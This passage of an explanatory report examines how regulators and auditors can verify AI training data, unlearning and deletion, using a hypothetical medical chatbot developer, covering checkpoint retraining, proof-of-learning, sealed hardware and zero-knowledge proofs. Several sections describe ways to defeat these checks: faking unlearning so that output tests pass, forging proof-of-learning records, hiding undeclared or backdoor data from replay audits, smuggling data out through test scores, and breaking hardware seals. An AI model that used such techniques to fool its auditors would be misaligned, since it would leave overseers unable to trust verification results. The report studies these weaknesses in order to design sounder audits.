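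On the stricter reading, the hash stays personal data for everyone as long as anyone can link it to the patient. The blockchain guidelines come close to this by saying, without distinguishing between holders, that a salted hash "will also be considered personal data". The anonymisation draft lets companies ignore differences between holders if they want a simpler and more cautious test, but says this is not a separate legal standard. After the Court's ruling, the looser reading describes the law more accurately.

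It gives Norvale less freedom than it might hope for. The draft contains several rules that bring hashes back under the GDPR:

- **Service providers.** A cloud company that stores the log on Norvale's instructions is judged from Norvale's position, even if it cannot identify anyone itself.
- **Onward transfer.** If the association is reasonably likely to pass the hash to someone who may be able to identify the patient, the hash becomes personal data for the association too.
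- **Promises.** A contract that forbids identification can support technical protection but does not count as a legal prohibition, and the EDPB cautions against relying on a holder's lack of motive.
- **Mixed data.** If one patient out of 100,000 remains identifiable, Norvale must treat the whole log as containing personal data unless it handles that part separately.

Once every copy of the letter and salt is gone, the two readings lead to much the same result. The blockchain guidelines accept that a company can meet an erasure request by making the remaining data anonymous. But if an old backup turns up, the hash can become personal data again, so the EDPB recommends reassessing the risk periodically. The rules could also change. In July 2026, the law firm SKW Schwarz noted that EU lawmakers were still discussing amendments to the GDPR that addressed, or had earlier addressed, the definition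 of personal data.

### Retraining the model without the letter

Deleting letter 4417 from the dataset does not change Norvale-Med 2.1, whose weights still reflect it. The effect may be too small to matter, or the model may output the patient's diagnosis. The EDPB's draft says that an AI model fails the third anonymity test if querying it yields a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person in the data. When nobody can trace how the conclusion arose, the draft suggests comparing the result with that of a version of the model made without the person's records.

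Exact unlearning means replacing the model with one trained without the deleted data. Norvale would start again from the general model and train on all the letters except letter 4417. This would be easier for Norvale than for the general model's developer, and Norvale could retrain once for a whole month's deletion requests. But each new model would need new safety tests and approval before patients used it.

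Retraining from a checkpoint, a saved intermediate version of the model, can avoid repeating some of the training. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a system that logs the order of the training examples, the random seeds and the learning rate for each small batch. To delete a record, the system returns to the last checkpoint before the record was first used and repeats the rest of the training with a blank in its place. On a model with 2.8 billion weights, the result after deleting a random 5% of examples matched a separately run version bit for bit.

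The method works only if the developer kept this log from the start, and X tested it on single processors under fixed conditions. The savings also disappear quickly. Norvale passes over its data three times, so each letter first appears somewhere in the first third of training. On average, deleting one letter means repeating

1 − (1/3 × 1/2) = 5/6,

or 83% of the run, even with a checkpoint at every step. For nine letters scattered at random, the earliest appears on average a tenth of the way through the first pass, and the share rises to 97%.

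Sharded training limits how far a letter's influence can spread. The best-known version, SISA, divides the data into separate groups (shards), trains a model on each, and combines their answers. If Norvale divides 100,000 letters into 20 groups, a single deletion requires retraining on only 5,000 letters. Twenty requests spread at random would affect, on average,

20 × (1 − 0.95²⁰) ≈ 13 groups.

With more groups, each deletion requires less retraining, but Norvale has to train and maintain more models, as *SoK* (2026), a survey of unlearning, points out. Each model also learns from fewer letters, so it may miss rare illnesses. The survey notes that some newer systems train small add-ons to a shared model instead, which would suit Norvale because it starts from someone else's model.

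### How well approximate unlearning holds

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights instead of repeating the training. A typical method trains the model to do worse on the letter it should forget, while continuing to train it on other letters so that it keeps its general ability. This takes much less computation than retraining, but the forgotten material often comes back.

Compressing a model can bring back data it has unlearned. Unlearning usually makes only small changes to the weights, to avoid damaging the model. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) explains that if these changes are smaller than the rounding steps used in compression, the original and unlearned models become identical once compressed. For example, a weight that unlearning moved from 0.312 to 0.318 becomes 0.3 in both models when rounded to one decimal place. The benchmark also includes simpler attacks, such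 as asking for randomly varied answers instead of the most likely one, or repeating key words in the question.

*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) found that storing weights in 4 bits generally weakened unlearning compared with 8 bits. Newer methods resist compression better, but unevenly. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reported tests in which 4-bit compression raised a model's score for repeating news text that was meant to have been unlearned from 1.1 to 5.8 on a 100-point scale, and its score for knowledge of the content from 19.4 to 28.8. On books, both scores fell.

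Further training can also undo unlearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that models quickly recover forgotten knowledge when trained on part of it, and that even harmless training on an unrelated task can have this effect. Norvale might remove a patient's details in March and accidentally restore them when it updates the chatbot in June. If it had published the weights, anyone could restore them on purpose. Norvale should therefore run its deletion test on the day of deletion and repeat it on every compressed or updated version.

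### Proving that the model has forgotten

An auditor who can only ask the model questions is easy to deceive. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, devised two ways to fake unlearning in image-recognition models. To fake forgetting a whole category, such as one person's face, they changed only the final layer, which turns the model's internal calculations into an answer. To fake forgetting individual pictures, they left the model unchanged and added a filter that recognised those pictures and gave answers typical of pictures the model had never seen. On average, the fakes passed tests based on the model's answers about 97% of the time.

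Zhou and colleagues then compared the internal calculations of the old and new models. If the developer has really removed some pictures, the calculations for them should change more than the calculations for similar pictures it kept. This check was correct in 98.9% of cases for whole categories and 94.9% for individual pictures, and it rejected more than 99% of the fakes. It assumes that the auditor sees the calculations of the model actually submitted. The experiments did not cover chatbots.

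The better check also requires the original model and the deleted pictures. To prove to an auditor that it had forgotten letter 4417, Norvale would have to keep the letter and a model trained on it. Balan and colleagues also warn that someone with access to both models may be able to infer or reconstruct the deleted data by comparing them.

Checking the procedure instead of the finished model reduces the problem but does not remove it. X's system can repeat the training without the deleted text, but its log keeps the record's identifier to mark the gap. The EDPB's draft on anonymisation likewise tells companies to keep documentation of how they anonymised data and tested the result. It need not contain the original data, but it may show whose data the company once had.

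A zero-knowledge proof could show, without revealing a committed record, that the developer left it out of training. In *zkUnlearner*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose such a system and try to prevent developers from cheating by using other data to imitate the deleted record's effect on training. The computation required is a serious obstacle. According to *ZK-APEX* (2025), earlier cryptographic proofs of unlearning were impractical because they had to cover a full retraining.

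A simpler arrangement is to check first and delete the evidence afterwards. Norvale could give an auditor temporary access to the letter and both models, have the auditor sign a statement of the result, and then delete the letter, its salt and the old model. The log would keep the signed statement and the deletion notice. Nobody could repeat the check later, so everyone else would have to trust the auditor. The patient could keep the letter and its salt, and use them to reopen the question if the chatbot revealed something from the letter.

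### Output filters in place of deletion

In its draft on web scraping, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) says that personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" once training is over. For now, it relies on filters to stop the finished system from revealing sensitive data. It wants developers to consider unlearning in the longer term, and says unlearning may replace filters or retraining if it can one day guarantee deletion.

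The law firm Squire Patton Boggs objects on its blog, Privacy World, that filters only hide the data, which remains in the weights. It also criticises the comparison with search engines that the EDPB relies on. A search engine can remove a result for one person and let that person check that it is gone, while a model's developer can offer nothing comparable. The objection is largely right, although the firm overlooks retraining, which does remove the data if the developer is willing to pay for it. Filters also fail completely once the weights are public, because anyone can run the model without the filters.

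A filter may need its own record of the people it protects. To stop the chatbot from revealing a patient's diagnosis, Norvale might have to keep the patient's name on a blocklist. It could store a keyed hash of the name instead, but it would have to keep the key for the filter to recognise the patient, and the hash would be personal data for as long as Norvale had the key.

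## Re-running training for an auditor and inspecting it inside sealed hardware

Norvale can commit to Eastmoor's letters and still train its model on other letters. An auditor can test for this by replay, which means repeating part of the training and checking that it leads to the same model. Repeating all of it is rarely affordable. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, note that a government that repeated every run in full would spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. The auditor therefore repeats only chosen stretches, but still needs the training data for them, which here includes patients' letters. Sealed hardware can reduce this exposure by letting the auditor's program read the letters without revealing them to the auditor.

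### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed the scheme on which most later work builds. They mainly wanted a company to be able to prove that it had trained a model and not stolen it. The check has four steps:

1. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals. It also records the settings, which items it used at each step, and a hash of those items.
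2. The auditor measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and selects the largest moves in each pass over the data. Honest training tends to move in small steps, while a forged record is more likely to contain jumps.
3. The developer hands over the data for the selected stretches, and the auditor checks it against the hashes.
4. The auditor repeats each stretch from its first checkpoint and accepts it if the result is close enough to the next one.

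The checkpoints cost little extra, because developers usually save some anyway in case a run crashes. The developer can also keep its data private until the auditor asks for particular items. But the auditor sees more of the data than one might expect. Suppose each of Norvale's three passes has 1,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 50, which divides the run into 60 stretches. An auditor who repeats two stretches from each pass redoes 10% of the training. Norvale shuffles the letters before every pass, so the auditor sees about

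1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

of them, or 27,000 of the 100,000 letters.

The scheme was also less secure than its inventors had hoped. All seven of them co-wrote *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which showed how to forge a record with less computation than training takes. A forger can hide false steps within the difference that the auditor tolerates. Since the auditor checks only the largest moves, a forger can also influence which stretches the auditor selects. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can prove such a check secure without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

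*SciCheck* (2026) addresses both weaknesses. Its auditor selects stretches using random numbers that become known only after the developer has committed to its checkpoints. To decide how much difference to tolerate, the auditor first repeats stretches of its own honest training and sets the limit slightly above the largest error it finds. This reduces the deviation a forger can hide but does not eliminate it.

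### Checking which data a model learned from

Choi and colleagues applied the method to training data. Their auditor receives the data, code and checkpoints, and runs two tests that need little compute before re-running any of the training.

One test prevents the developer from designing false data that would lead to the finished model by requiring it to calculate the random seed for training from a hash of the whole dataset. The seed determines the order of the data and, for a model trained from scratch, its initial weights. Changing one letter of the dataset therefore changes the order of all the data, and the checkpoints no longer fit that order.

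The other test relies on language models being unusually good at predicting text they have just trained on. If Norvale claims to have used letter 4417 between checkpoints 12 and 13, the model's predictions for that letter should improve abruptly at checkpoint 13. In experiments with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, checking 1% of the data was enough to expose checkpoints that a developer had faked by averaging two others. The two tests together use about 1.3% as much computing as the original training, and replaying suspicious stretches takes more.

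Neither test can find data that the developer never declared, because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Replaying the training can reveal such data if the auditor repeats the stretch that used it. If Norvale used 2,000 undeclared letters in a single stretch, the weights would probably move suspiciously far. A hundred letters might cause no visible jump, and an auditor who repeats six of the 60 stretches at random has only a 10% chance of picking the right one. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that certain inputs set off), since either may involve very little data. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, so nobody can commit to the data in advance. That is a serious gap for AI agents, which developers train largely this way.

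### Why different chips produce different models

A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order in which it adds the numbers. With three significant digits,

(1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 = 1.00, but 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) = 1.01.

Most AI training runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which split each sum among thousands of small units. Different types of GPU split the sums differently, so their results differ slightly, and these differences grow as training continues. When Jia and colleagues repeated the entire training of an image-recognition model with the same data, order and initial weights, the result differed from the original almost as much as an independently trained model would. When they repeated one step at a time, the difference was about a thousand times smaller. Auditors therefore replay short stretches of training and have to tolerate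 some error.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to eliminate the error. The developer calculates with more digits than the model needs and rounds after every layer. The auditor's chip will usually round the same way. When a value is close to the boundary between rounding up and down, the developer records the direction, and the auditor copies it. For both GPT-2 and an image-recognition model, this produced identical weights across three types of GPU. Training took 20% to 40% longer for the developer and 30% to 70% longer for the auditor. For GPT-2, the rounding record took up about 20 megabytes per step.

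Exact replay also makes disputes easier to settle. The developer and auditor each put hashes of their checkpoints in a Merkle tree and compare roots. If the roots differ, they work down the tree to find the first checkpoint on which they disagree, which takes at most ten comparisons for 1,024 checkpoints. A judge then needs to repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the previous one. This protects the developer from an incompetent or dishonest auditor, who can no longer simply declare that the training was wrong.

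*Hawkeye* (2026) explores how an auditor without the developer's type of GPU could imitate that GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. The company Gensyn instead fixed the order of every sum during training. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting language model, which has 1.6 billion weights. Any step of its training can be repeated bit for bit on ordinary hardware, but the training took about five times as long as with standard software.

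All of OPEN-1B's training data is public, so Gensyn had no patient privacy to protect. Exact replay does not reduce what Norvale's auditor sees. Srivastava and colleagues note that if a model's weights are secret, their method works only with auditors the developer is willing to show the weights to. Choi and colleagues likewise assume an auditor who can keep secrets. They suggest that the developer could hand over only hashes at first, then supply the data and weights on an isolated group of computers that both sides trust.

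### Remote attestation step by step

A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that hides its contents from the machine's owner and can prove which program it runs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two guarantees that such an environment can offer. Integrity, as the paper uses the word, means that the output came from running the stated program on the stated input. Confidentiality means that outsiders learn only what the program releases.

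Remote attestation is the procedure by which the chip convinces someone elsewhere that the right program is running. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use it to test a secret model with secret questions. At Norvale, their procedure would work as follows:

1. The chip loads the program that will manage the audit, whose code anyone can inspect, and calculates a hash of it and of the chip's own basic software. This is called measuring the program.
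2. The program creates a fresh pair of keys. The chip signs the measurement and the public key, using a secret key built into the hardware.
3. Norvale and the auditor each check the signature with the chip maker's public key. They also compare the measurement with the hash of the code they inspected.
4. Norvale encrypts its model so that only this program can read it, and the auditor does the same with the test. Both enter the sealed area, where the program decrypts and hashes them.
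5. The program runs the test and releases one overall result. The chip signs a statement that links the result to the hashes of the model and the test.
6. The statement goes into a public transparency log, and the sealed area shuts down.

The auditor never sees the weights, and Norvale never sees the questions, so it cannot train its model to answer them.

An auditor could use the same procedure to check training data. A program could check Eastmoor's signature and the licence on each of the 100,000 letters and report only how many failed. It could also calculate how often the model recognises urgent cases in each ethnic group. The original Article 10(5) of the AI Act kept outside auditors from accessing the data needed for this calculation. A sealed program would let the auditor control the calculation without reading the data, although regulators might still count that as access.

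A result from trusted hardware is only as reliable as the data the hardware receives. Allen and colleagues give the example of a program that fetches a weather report. The hardware can prove which website the report came from, but not that the report is correct. Similarly, it can prove that every letter in a dataset has a licence, but not that Norvale-Med 2.1 was trained on that dataset.

Replay inside the sealed area can supply some of the missing evidence. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a customer repeats selected blocks of a company's secret training process in a trusted execution environment. Matching hashes show that nobody altered the recorded values, and a numerical comparison shows that the calculation was right to within rounding error. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a system that checks the calculations during training. An ordinary GPU does most of the computing,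 while a trusted execution environment recalculates a random sample of steps and stops the run if the results differ too much. If the checks pass, the system certifies the finished model. Norvale could use such a system on the GPUs it already owns.

### What sealed hardware costs

Schnabl and colleagues tested their design on Amazon's cloud with Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights. They ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. Amazon's sealed environment had no GPU, so the model produced only 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the GPU. Most of the extra cost came from using a CPU, which was about 22 times as expensive as the GPU even without sealing.

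Memory was also limited, so they compressed the model. The compressed version answered 51.4% of the general-knowledge questions correctly, while the original, which ran with slightly different settings, got 58.9%. The sealed program can certify that it made the compressed model from the original, but a regulator should hesitate to assume that a result for one holds for the other.

Sealed GPUs have since made both problems much smaller. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that sealing reduced the output of two language models by 17.7% and 21.1% on a single H100, a GPU that NVIDIA introduced in 2022. Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) measured a loss on newer chips of 1% to 3% with well-chosen settings, and 30% to 40% with unsuitable software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai,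 a company that may have an interest in low figures, but they compared sealed and unsealed runs on the same machine and published the high figures too.

Training on eight of these GPUs took 10% to 13% longer when sealed, and 24% longer with a less precise number format. Almost all of the delay came from encrypting the data the GPUs sent each other.

Norvale could probably fit its training on one such machine, so it could run the whole process in sealed hardware and give the auditor a signed statement identifying the dataset and the resulting model. This would be far cheaper than exact replay and would cover every step.

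A developer that trains on thousands of GPUs would have more difficulty. According to Asad and Grunseid, sealing blocks direct transfers between GPUs in different machines, so the data has to go through the machines' ordinary processors. They did not measure how much this slows training. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's B300 systems can seal groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs within a machine, but the owner's software still manages the network that connects them. For the largest models, replaying sampled stretches of the run in a small sealed machine therefore looks more practical than sealing the entire run.

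Most work on sealed audits still consists of prototypes and speed tests. Schnabl and colleagues say that the approach of a 2023 project by OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software, lacked generality and reproducibility.

### Trusting the chip and its maker

Everyone who relies on an attestation has to trust the company that made the chip. If that company signed a false measurement, or a government forced it to, neither Norvale nor the auditor could tell. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers. A reader who insists on matching attestations from two makers is safe from a false result unless both fail. But the model and the test questions are then on two chips, and a weakness in either can expose them. The added risk seems worthwhile for a public benchmark score, but less so for an audit that processes patients' letters.

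Researchers have also broken the seal from outside, for example by inferring secrets from patterns in encrypted memory, interrupting a sealed program at a chosen moment, or misleading the processor about where its memory is. Makers can fix some of these weaknesses with software updates, and because the measurement covers that software, an auditor can refuse statements from chips without the fix. A stolen signing key is worse. Srivastava and colleagues warn that customers lose all protection if an attacker extracts the key from even one GPU, since the attacker can then sign statements about programs that never ran.

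Norvale would have a good opportunity for such an attack if it kept the machine in its own building. Running the audit at a cloud company with no stake in the result would make cheating much harder, and the seal would still stop the cloud company's staff from reading the letters. Norvale could also delete the letters from the sealed machine after each audit, which would limit what a weakness discovered later could expose.

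### Results that leak by themselves

Even a perfect seal does not protect privacy if the result itself reveals a secret. Suppose the auditor's program may report how many letters mention HIV. It reports 212 for the whole collection, and 211 when the auditor excludes letter 4417. The auditor now knows that letter 4417 mentions HIV. Limiting the number of questions helps, as does adding random noise to the answers, which is the basis of differential privacy.

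A dishonest auditor could also smuggle data out by hiding it in an ordinary-looking test score. Five digits are enough to encode any birth date in a century (about 36,500 days), so a score with ten decimal places could hold two. Rounding the score to a whole percentage leaves only 101 possible values, which is too few to encode even one birth date.

Norvale could look for such tricks by reading the auditor's program, but the auditor may not want to show it. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the auditor shares the test code and questions only with the regulator, so the developer has to rely on the audit releasing only one overall result. A reasonable compromise would be to let Norvale inspect the code and keep only the questions secret.

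### Audits between rival states

Choi and colleagues point out that countries developing AI for military use may not believe each other's claims about it, which makes it hard to agree on limits. Attestation would seem useful here because no state would let a rival's inspectors read its training data, but the sealed systems measured above rely on chips or cloud services from Amazon, Intel and NVIDIA, all American companies. China has little reason to accept an American company's signature as evidence about an American laboratory, and the United States might suspect that China had extracted a key from a chip it held.

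The isolated computers that Choi and colleagues suggest would depend less on any chip maker. Both states could inspect the machines, guard the building together and control everything that leaves it. They could replay parts of a training run there without relying on a secret key inside a chip. They would still have to agree on who supplies the machines, and a hidden flaw in the hardware could falsify the replay too, but inspecting one small site thoroughly is easier than inspecting every data centre in two countries.

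### Supervised access by a human auditor

The simplest alternative is for the auditor to sign a confidentiality agreement, visit Norvale and read the records on an offline computer while an employee watches. This needs no special hardware. Schnabl and colleagues note that audits today rely on contracts or manual procedures.

| | Replay on the auditor's computers | Program in sealed hardware | Supervised human access |
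|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor sees | Letters and weights for the chosen stretches | The agreed result | The records that Norvale opens |
| What prevents a leak | Confidentiality agreement | The chip and the limits on results | Agreement and supervision |
| Unexpected problems | Auditor can investigate | Missed unless the program tests for them | Auditor can ask about them |
| How Norvale might cheat | Undeclared data in stretches nobody repeats | Supplying a dataset it did not use | Showing altered or selected files |

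People are much better than programs at noticing things nobody thought to look for. Someone reading the letters might see that Norvale's filter removed patients' names from the first line but left them in the doctor's closing remarks. A sealed program would detect this only if its author had anticipated it. An auditor can also ask an engineer why a test was repeated four times and judge whether the answer makes sense.

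The agreement protects Norvale better than it protects the patients. If the auditor reveals what the letters say, Norvale can sue for damages, but the patients usually have no part in the contract. The agreement also can't undo the auditor's learning of a neighbour's diagnosis. Supervision gives Norvale some control over the audit, since its staff choose the computer and open the files. The auditor can guard against altered files by bringing a device that hashes each letter and checks the hash against the published root of the dataset.

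Norvale and its auditor could combine the two approaches. A sealed program could search all 100,000 letters for names that the filter missed, report how many it found, and select 20 letters at random for the auditor to read under supervision. This would expose only 20 letters to a human reader, compared with 27,000 in the replay described earlier, and the auditor might still notice a problem that the program's author had not foreseen.

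## Zero-knowledge proofs about training data and training runs

Replay shows the auditor some of the patients' letters, and sealed hardware requires trust in the company that made the chip. A zero-knowledge proof avoids both problems. Norvale does the calculation on its own computers and sends the auditor a file, which the auditor checks mathematically without seeing any letters or weights. Proving a calculation takes far more computation than doing it, so many systems prove something narrower than "this model came from this data". An auditor who overlooks the difference can draw the wrong conclusion from a valid proof.

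### What a proof guarantees

A proof concerns a statement with a public part and a hidden part. For Norvale, the public part might be commitments to its dataset and to the weights of Norvale-Med 2.1. The hidden part would be the letters, the weights and every intermediate result of training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the properties such a proof needs.

Completeness here means that if the statement is true and Norvale follows the procedure, the auditor's check succeeds. The term does not refer to whether a record is complete. Soundness means that if the statement is false, a developer with realistic computing power has at most a negligible chance of passing the check.

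Zero knowledge means that the auditor learns nothing about the hidden part except that the statement is true. To show that a proof system has this property, cryptographers describe a program that never sees the hidden data but produces files that nobody can tell apart from real proofs. The auditor could have run that program without Norvale's help, so a real proof cannot reveal anything more about the letters.

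Most systems also aim for succinct proofs, which are small and quick to check. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called ZkAudit, which can take five and a half minutes to prove one training step. The proof is about 9 kilobytes long, and an auditor can check it in 10 milliseconds.

Some proof systems still require a little trust in people, because they use public numbers calculated from a secret, and anyone who kept the secret could forge proofs. ZkAudit can use numbers to which more than 75 parties contributed. These are safe as long as at least one party was honest, which is a much weaker assumption than trusting a single chip maker.

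### One training step as a list of equations

Suppose a tiny model scores a patient's urgency by multiplying the number of symptoms by its only weight, 0.84. A patient with two symptoms gets a score of 1.68, but the correct score is 1.00. Training lowers the weight by the error times the number of symptoms times a learning rate of 0.1. Proof systems calculate with whole numbers, so Norvale writes everything in hundredths:

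1. Score: 84 × 2 = 168
2. Error: 168 − 100 = 68
3. Gradient (the direction and size of the correction): 68 × 2 = 136
4. Change: 136 / 10, rounded to the nearest whole number, = 14
5. New weight: 84 − 14 = 70

The rounding is awkward, because a proof system can check additions, multiplications and whether a number lies in a permitted range, but not division. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues replace "b is a divided by c, rounded" with

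2a + c = 2c × b + r, where 0 ≤ r < 2c.

Here 2 × 136 + 10 = 20 × 14 + 2, and the remainder of 2 is in the range. A developer who claimed the answer was 13 would need a remainder of 22, which is too large. When Waiwitlikhit and colleagues always rounded down instead of to the nearest integer, the accuracy of their image-recognition models fell by up to 11 percentage points. For functions such as exponentials, the system uses a public table of permitted inputs and outputs, and the developer proves that each pair it used is in the table.

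A real training step produces a vast number of such equations, many of them long sums. Liang and colleagues use a method called sumcheck, which lets the auditor check a sum without adding it up. Suppose Norvale has committed to a table of four numbers, 3, 1, 4 and 2, and claims that their sum is 10. The formula T(a, b) = 3 + a − 2b gives these numbers when a and b are each 0 or 1.

1. Norvale adds up over b only, which leaves a formula in a: T(a, 0) + T(a, 1) = 4 + 2a. The auditor checks that its values for a = 0 and a = 1, which are 4 and 6, add up to 10.
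2. The auditor picks a random value for a, say 5, for which the formula gives 14. Norvale sends T(5, b) = 8 − 2b, and the auditor checks that 8 + 6 = 14.
3. The auditor picks a random value for b, say 7, for which this formula gives −6. Norvale proves from its commitment that T(5, 7) is indeed −6.

If the sum were not 10, Norvale would have to send a false formula in step 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula would almost certainly give the wrong value at a random point. Norvale would then need another false formula in step 2, and the commitment would expose it in step 3. Real systems draw the random values from about 2²⁵⁵ numbers, so it is practically impossible for a false sum to pass by luck. The protocol needs only 30 rounds for a table of a billion entries.

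The formulas in this example reveal something about the table, so real systems hide them with random numbers. These systems can also replace the auditor's random choices with a hash of everything sent so far. Norvale then doesn't need the auditor to be present, and anyone can check the finished file later.

### Why training costs more to prove than an answer

To prove that a model gave a certain answer, a developer needs equations only for the calculation that leads from the question to the answer. A training step includes that calculation and then works backwards through the model to calculate how to change each weight. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that each matrix multiplication in the forward calculation requires two more in the backward one. The developer also has to prove the changes to the weights, and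 repeat all of this for every training step.

Training also needs more precise numbers, because many of the changes to the model's weights are tiny. In ZkAudit, each doubling of the precision roughly doubled the proving time for one image, from 47.5 seconds at the lowest setting to 328 seconds at the highest.

Training is much harder to prove than a single pass through a model. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the zkLLM system can prove one pass through a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. Kaizen, a system from 2024, takes about as long (882 seconds) to prove a single training step of an image-recognition network with 10.1 million weights, which is almost 1,300 times smaller. The comparison is rough because the systems use different methods and hardware, but a training run has thousands or millions of such steps.

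### Proofs of the whole training run

The strongest statement a developer can prove is that a stated procedure, run on a committed dataset, produced a committed model. Garg and colleagues published the first practical proofs of this kind in 2023, for logistic regression, a simple statistical method. Liang and colleagues report that a model with about 1,000 weights took an hour to commit and another 10 minutes to prove, and that the proof was 350 megabytes.

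Later systems handle neural networks. zkDL works on image-recognition networks with tens of millions of weights. Kaizen's proofs are only 1.63 megabytes, and an auditor can check one in 130 milliseconds. Allen and colleagues credit Kaizen with improving how proofs of many steps are combined. If the proofs were not combined, an auditor would receive thousands of separate files. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that neither system covers softmax, which language models use throughout to turn raw scores into probabilities.

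At Kaizen's speed, proving a 3,000-step run like Norvale's would take 31 days. A chatbot's model usually has billions of weights, so Norvale could not use this method for all of them.

It might manage if it trained only a small add-on. A common technique called LoRA leaves the original weights alone and adds two narrow matrices to each layer. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a typical add-on has

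8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 weights,

compared with 16.8 million in the layer itself. The proof still has to follow the calculation through the original weights, but there are 256 times fewer changes to prove. *ReplayAudit* (2026) lists a proving time of 122 to 249 seconds per training step for VeriLoRA, a system built for this technique.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports proving times of 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step of 2,048 tokens. If Norvale's 100,000 letters average 500 words, three passes over them come to about 200 million tokens, or 98,000 steps. The proofs would take 19 to 35 days on one machine, or about a day on 35 machines. That is expensive for a small company but conceivable for a product that hospitals rely on.

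### Questions about committed data and weights

A publisher or patient might ask questions that a proof of training alone does not answer, so ZkAudit adds a second stage. In the first stage, the developer commits to the data, uses public random numbers to set its order in training, and proves each training step. In the second, the developer runs an auditor's program on the committed data and weights, then returns the result with a proof that it is correct.

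In one of its examples, which concerns copyright, a photographer suspects that a developer used one of their pictures. A program reduces each training picture to a list of features and compares it with the features of the photographer's picture. The developer proves that none is similar, without showing any of the training pictures. For 1,020 photographs of flowers, this cost $108, or about 10 cents a picture. Counting how many pictures show people from different demographic groups would cost the same.

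Another audit checked whether a film-recommendation system ranked a film lower than it should, which cost $0.42 for a rough answer and $10.59 for a more precise one. Finding out how different training would change the recommendations cost $8,456, because it required proving two training runs.

The loss of accuracy was small. A model that recognised skin diseases was right 38.5% of the time, compared with 39.0% after ordinary training. But Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, who carried out whole training runs, only estimated the cost of proving them, by scaling up the cost of the proofs. Their models, with a few million weights, were also much smaller than those behind chatbots.

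Norvale could use the same two stages instead of a sealed program to check hospital signatures or compare results between ethnic groups. This would require far more computation, but the auditor would not have to trust a chip.

### Proving that a hospital authorised the data

Eastmoor may care less about how Norvale trained the model than about whether it used the letters the hospital had approved. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) aims to prove this without proving the training steps. The hospital signs a description of the dataset that includes the dataset's Merkle root. The developer trains the model and commits to the signed description and to the change in each layer's weights. A program then derives a list of random-looking numbers from the random values used in the commitments to the description and its signature. It multiplies these numbers by the weight changes to get one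 number per layer. The developer proves that the signature is valid and that the multiplication is correct.

A proof for 32 layers took 1.45 seconds on a laptop, which is very fast. However, the speed figures need checking, because the reported times for 8, 16 and 32 layers match those for one, two and three datasets to a hundredth of a millisecond.

A more serious problem is that nothing in the proof connects the weight changes to the letters. Suppose a layer has two weights and the random-looking numbers are 3 and 5. If training on Eastmoor's letters changed the weights by 0.2 and −0.1, the result is

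3 × 0.2 + 5 × (−0.1) = 0.1.

If Norvale trained on stolen letters instead, and the weights changed by 0.4 and 0.1, the result is 1.7. Both multiplications are correct, so both proofs are valid. Namazi and colleagues claim that a model could not have reached its final state without exposure to the authorised data, but their formal definition of a forgery covers only proofs based on a description that the hospital never signed. The proof also includes a hash of the user's question and the chatbot's answer, but it does not check that the committed model produced that answer. For an auditor, a valid ZKPROV proof is therefore evidence only that Norvale has Eastmoor's signature on a dataset.

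*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* closes this gap by proving the training steps themselves. Each step's proof shows that the letters used in it belong to the committed dataset. The auditor can recompute which letters were used from a public random seed, or the developer can keep the selection hidden and prove only that the letters belong to the dataset. The proof can also enforce quotas. If Eastmoor required that psychiatric letters make up no more than 5% of each pass, Norvale could prove that it had kept to this limit without revealing which letters were psychiatric.

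### Proving that something was absent

A publisher wants the opposite assurance, that its novel was not in the training data. The zero-knowledge sets that Meiklejohn and colleagues propose can prove that the novel is absent from a committed dataset. But Norvale could commit to a dataset it never used, so the proof applies to the model only if a proof of training refers to the same commitment. The two proofs together show that the model's training, from its stated starting point, did not include that exact text.

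An exact search like this takes little computation, because the developer only has to open one place in the tree. ZkAudit's comparison of features can also find near-copies, but it has to examine every item. At 10.6 cents each, 100,000 items would cost about $10,600, and a billion would cost more than $100 million. The price per item may well be different for text than for pictures, but the total would still grow with the collection. For a web-sized dataset, a publisher can therefore expect a proof about exact copies long before one about paraphrases.

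### Testing the finished model without revealing it

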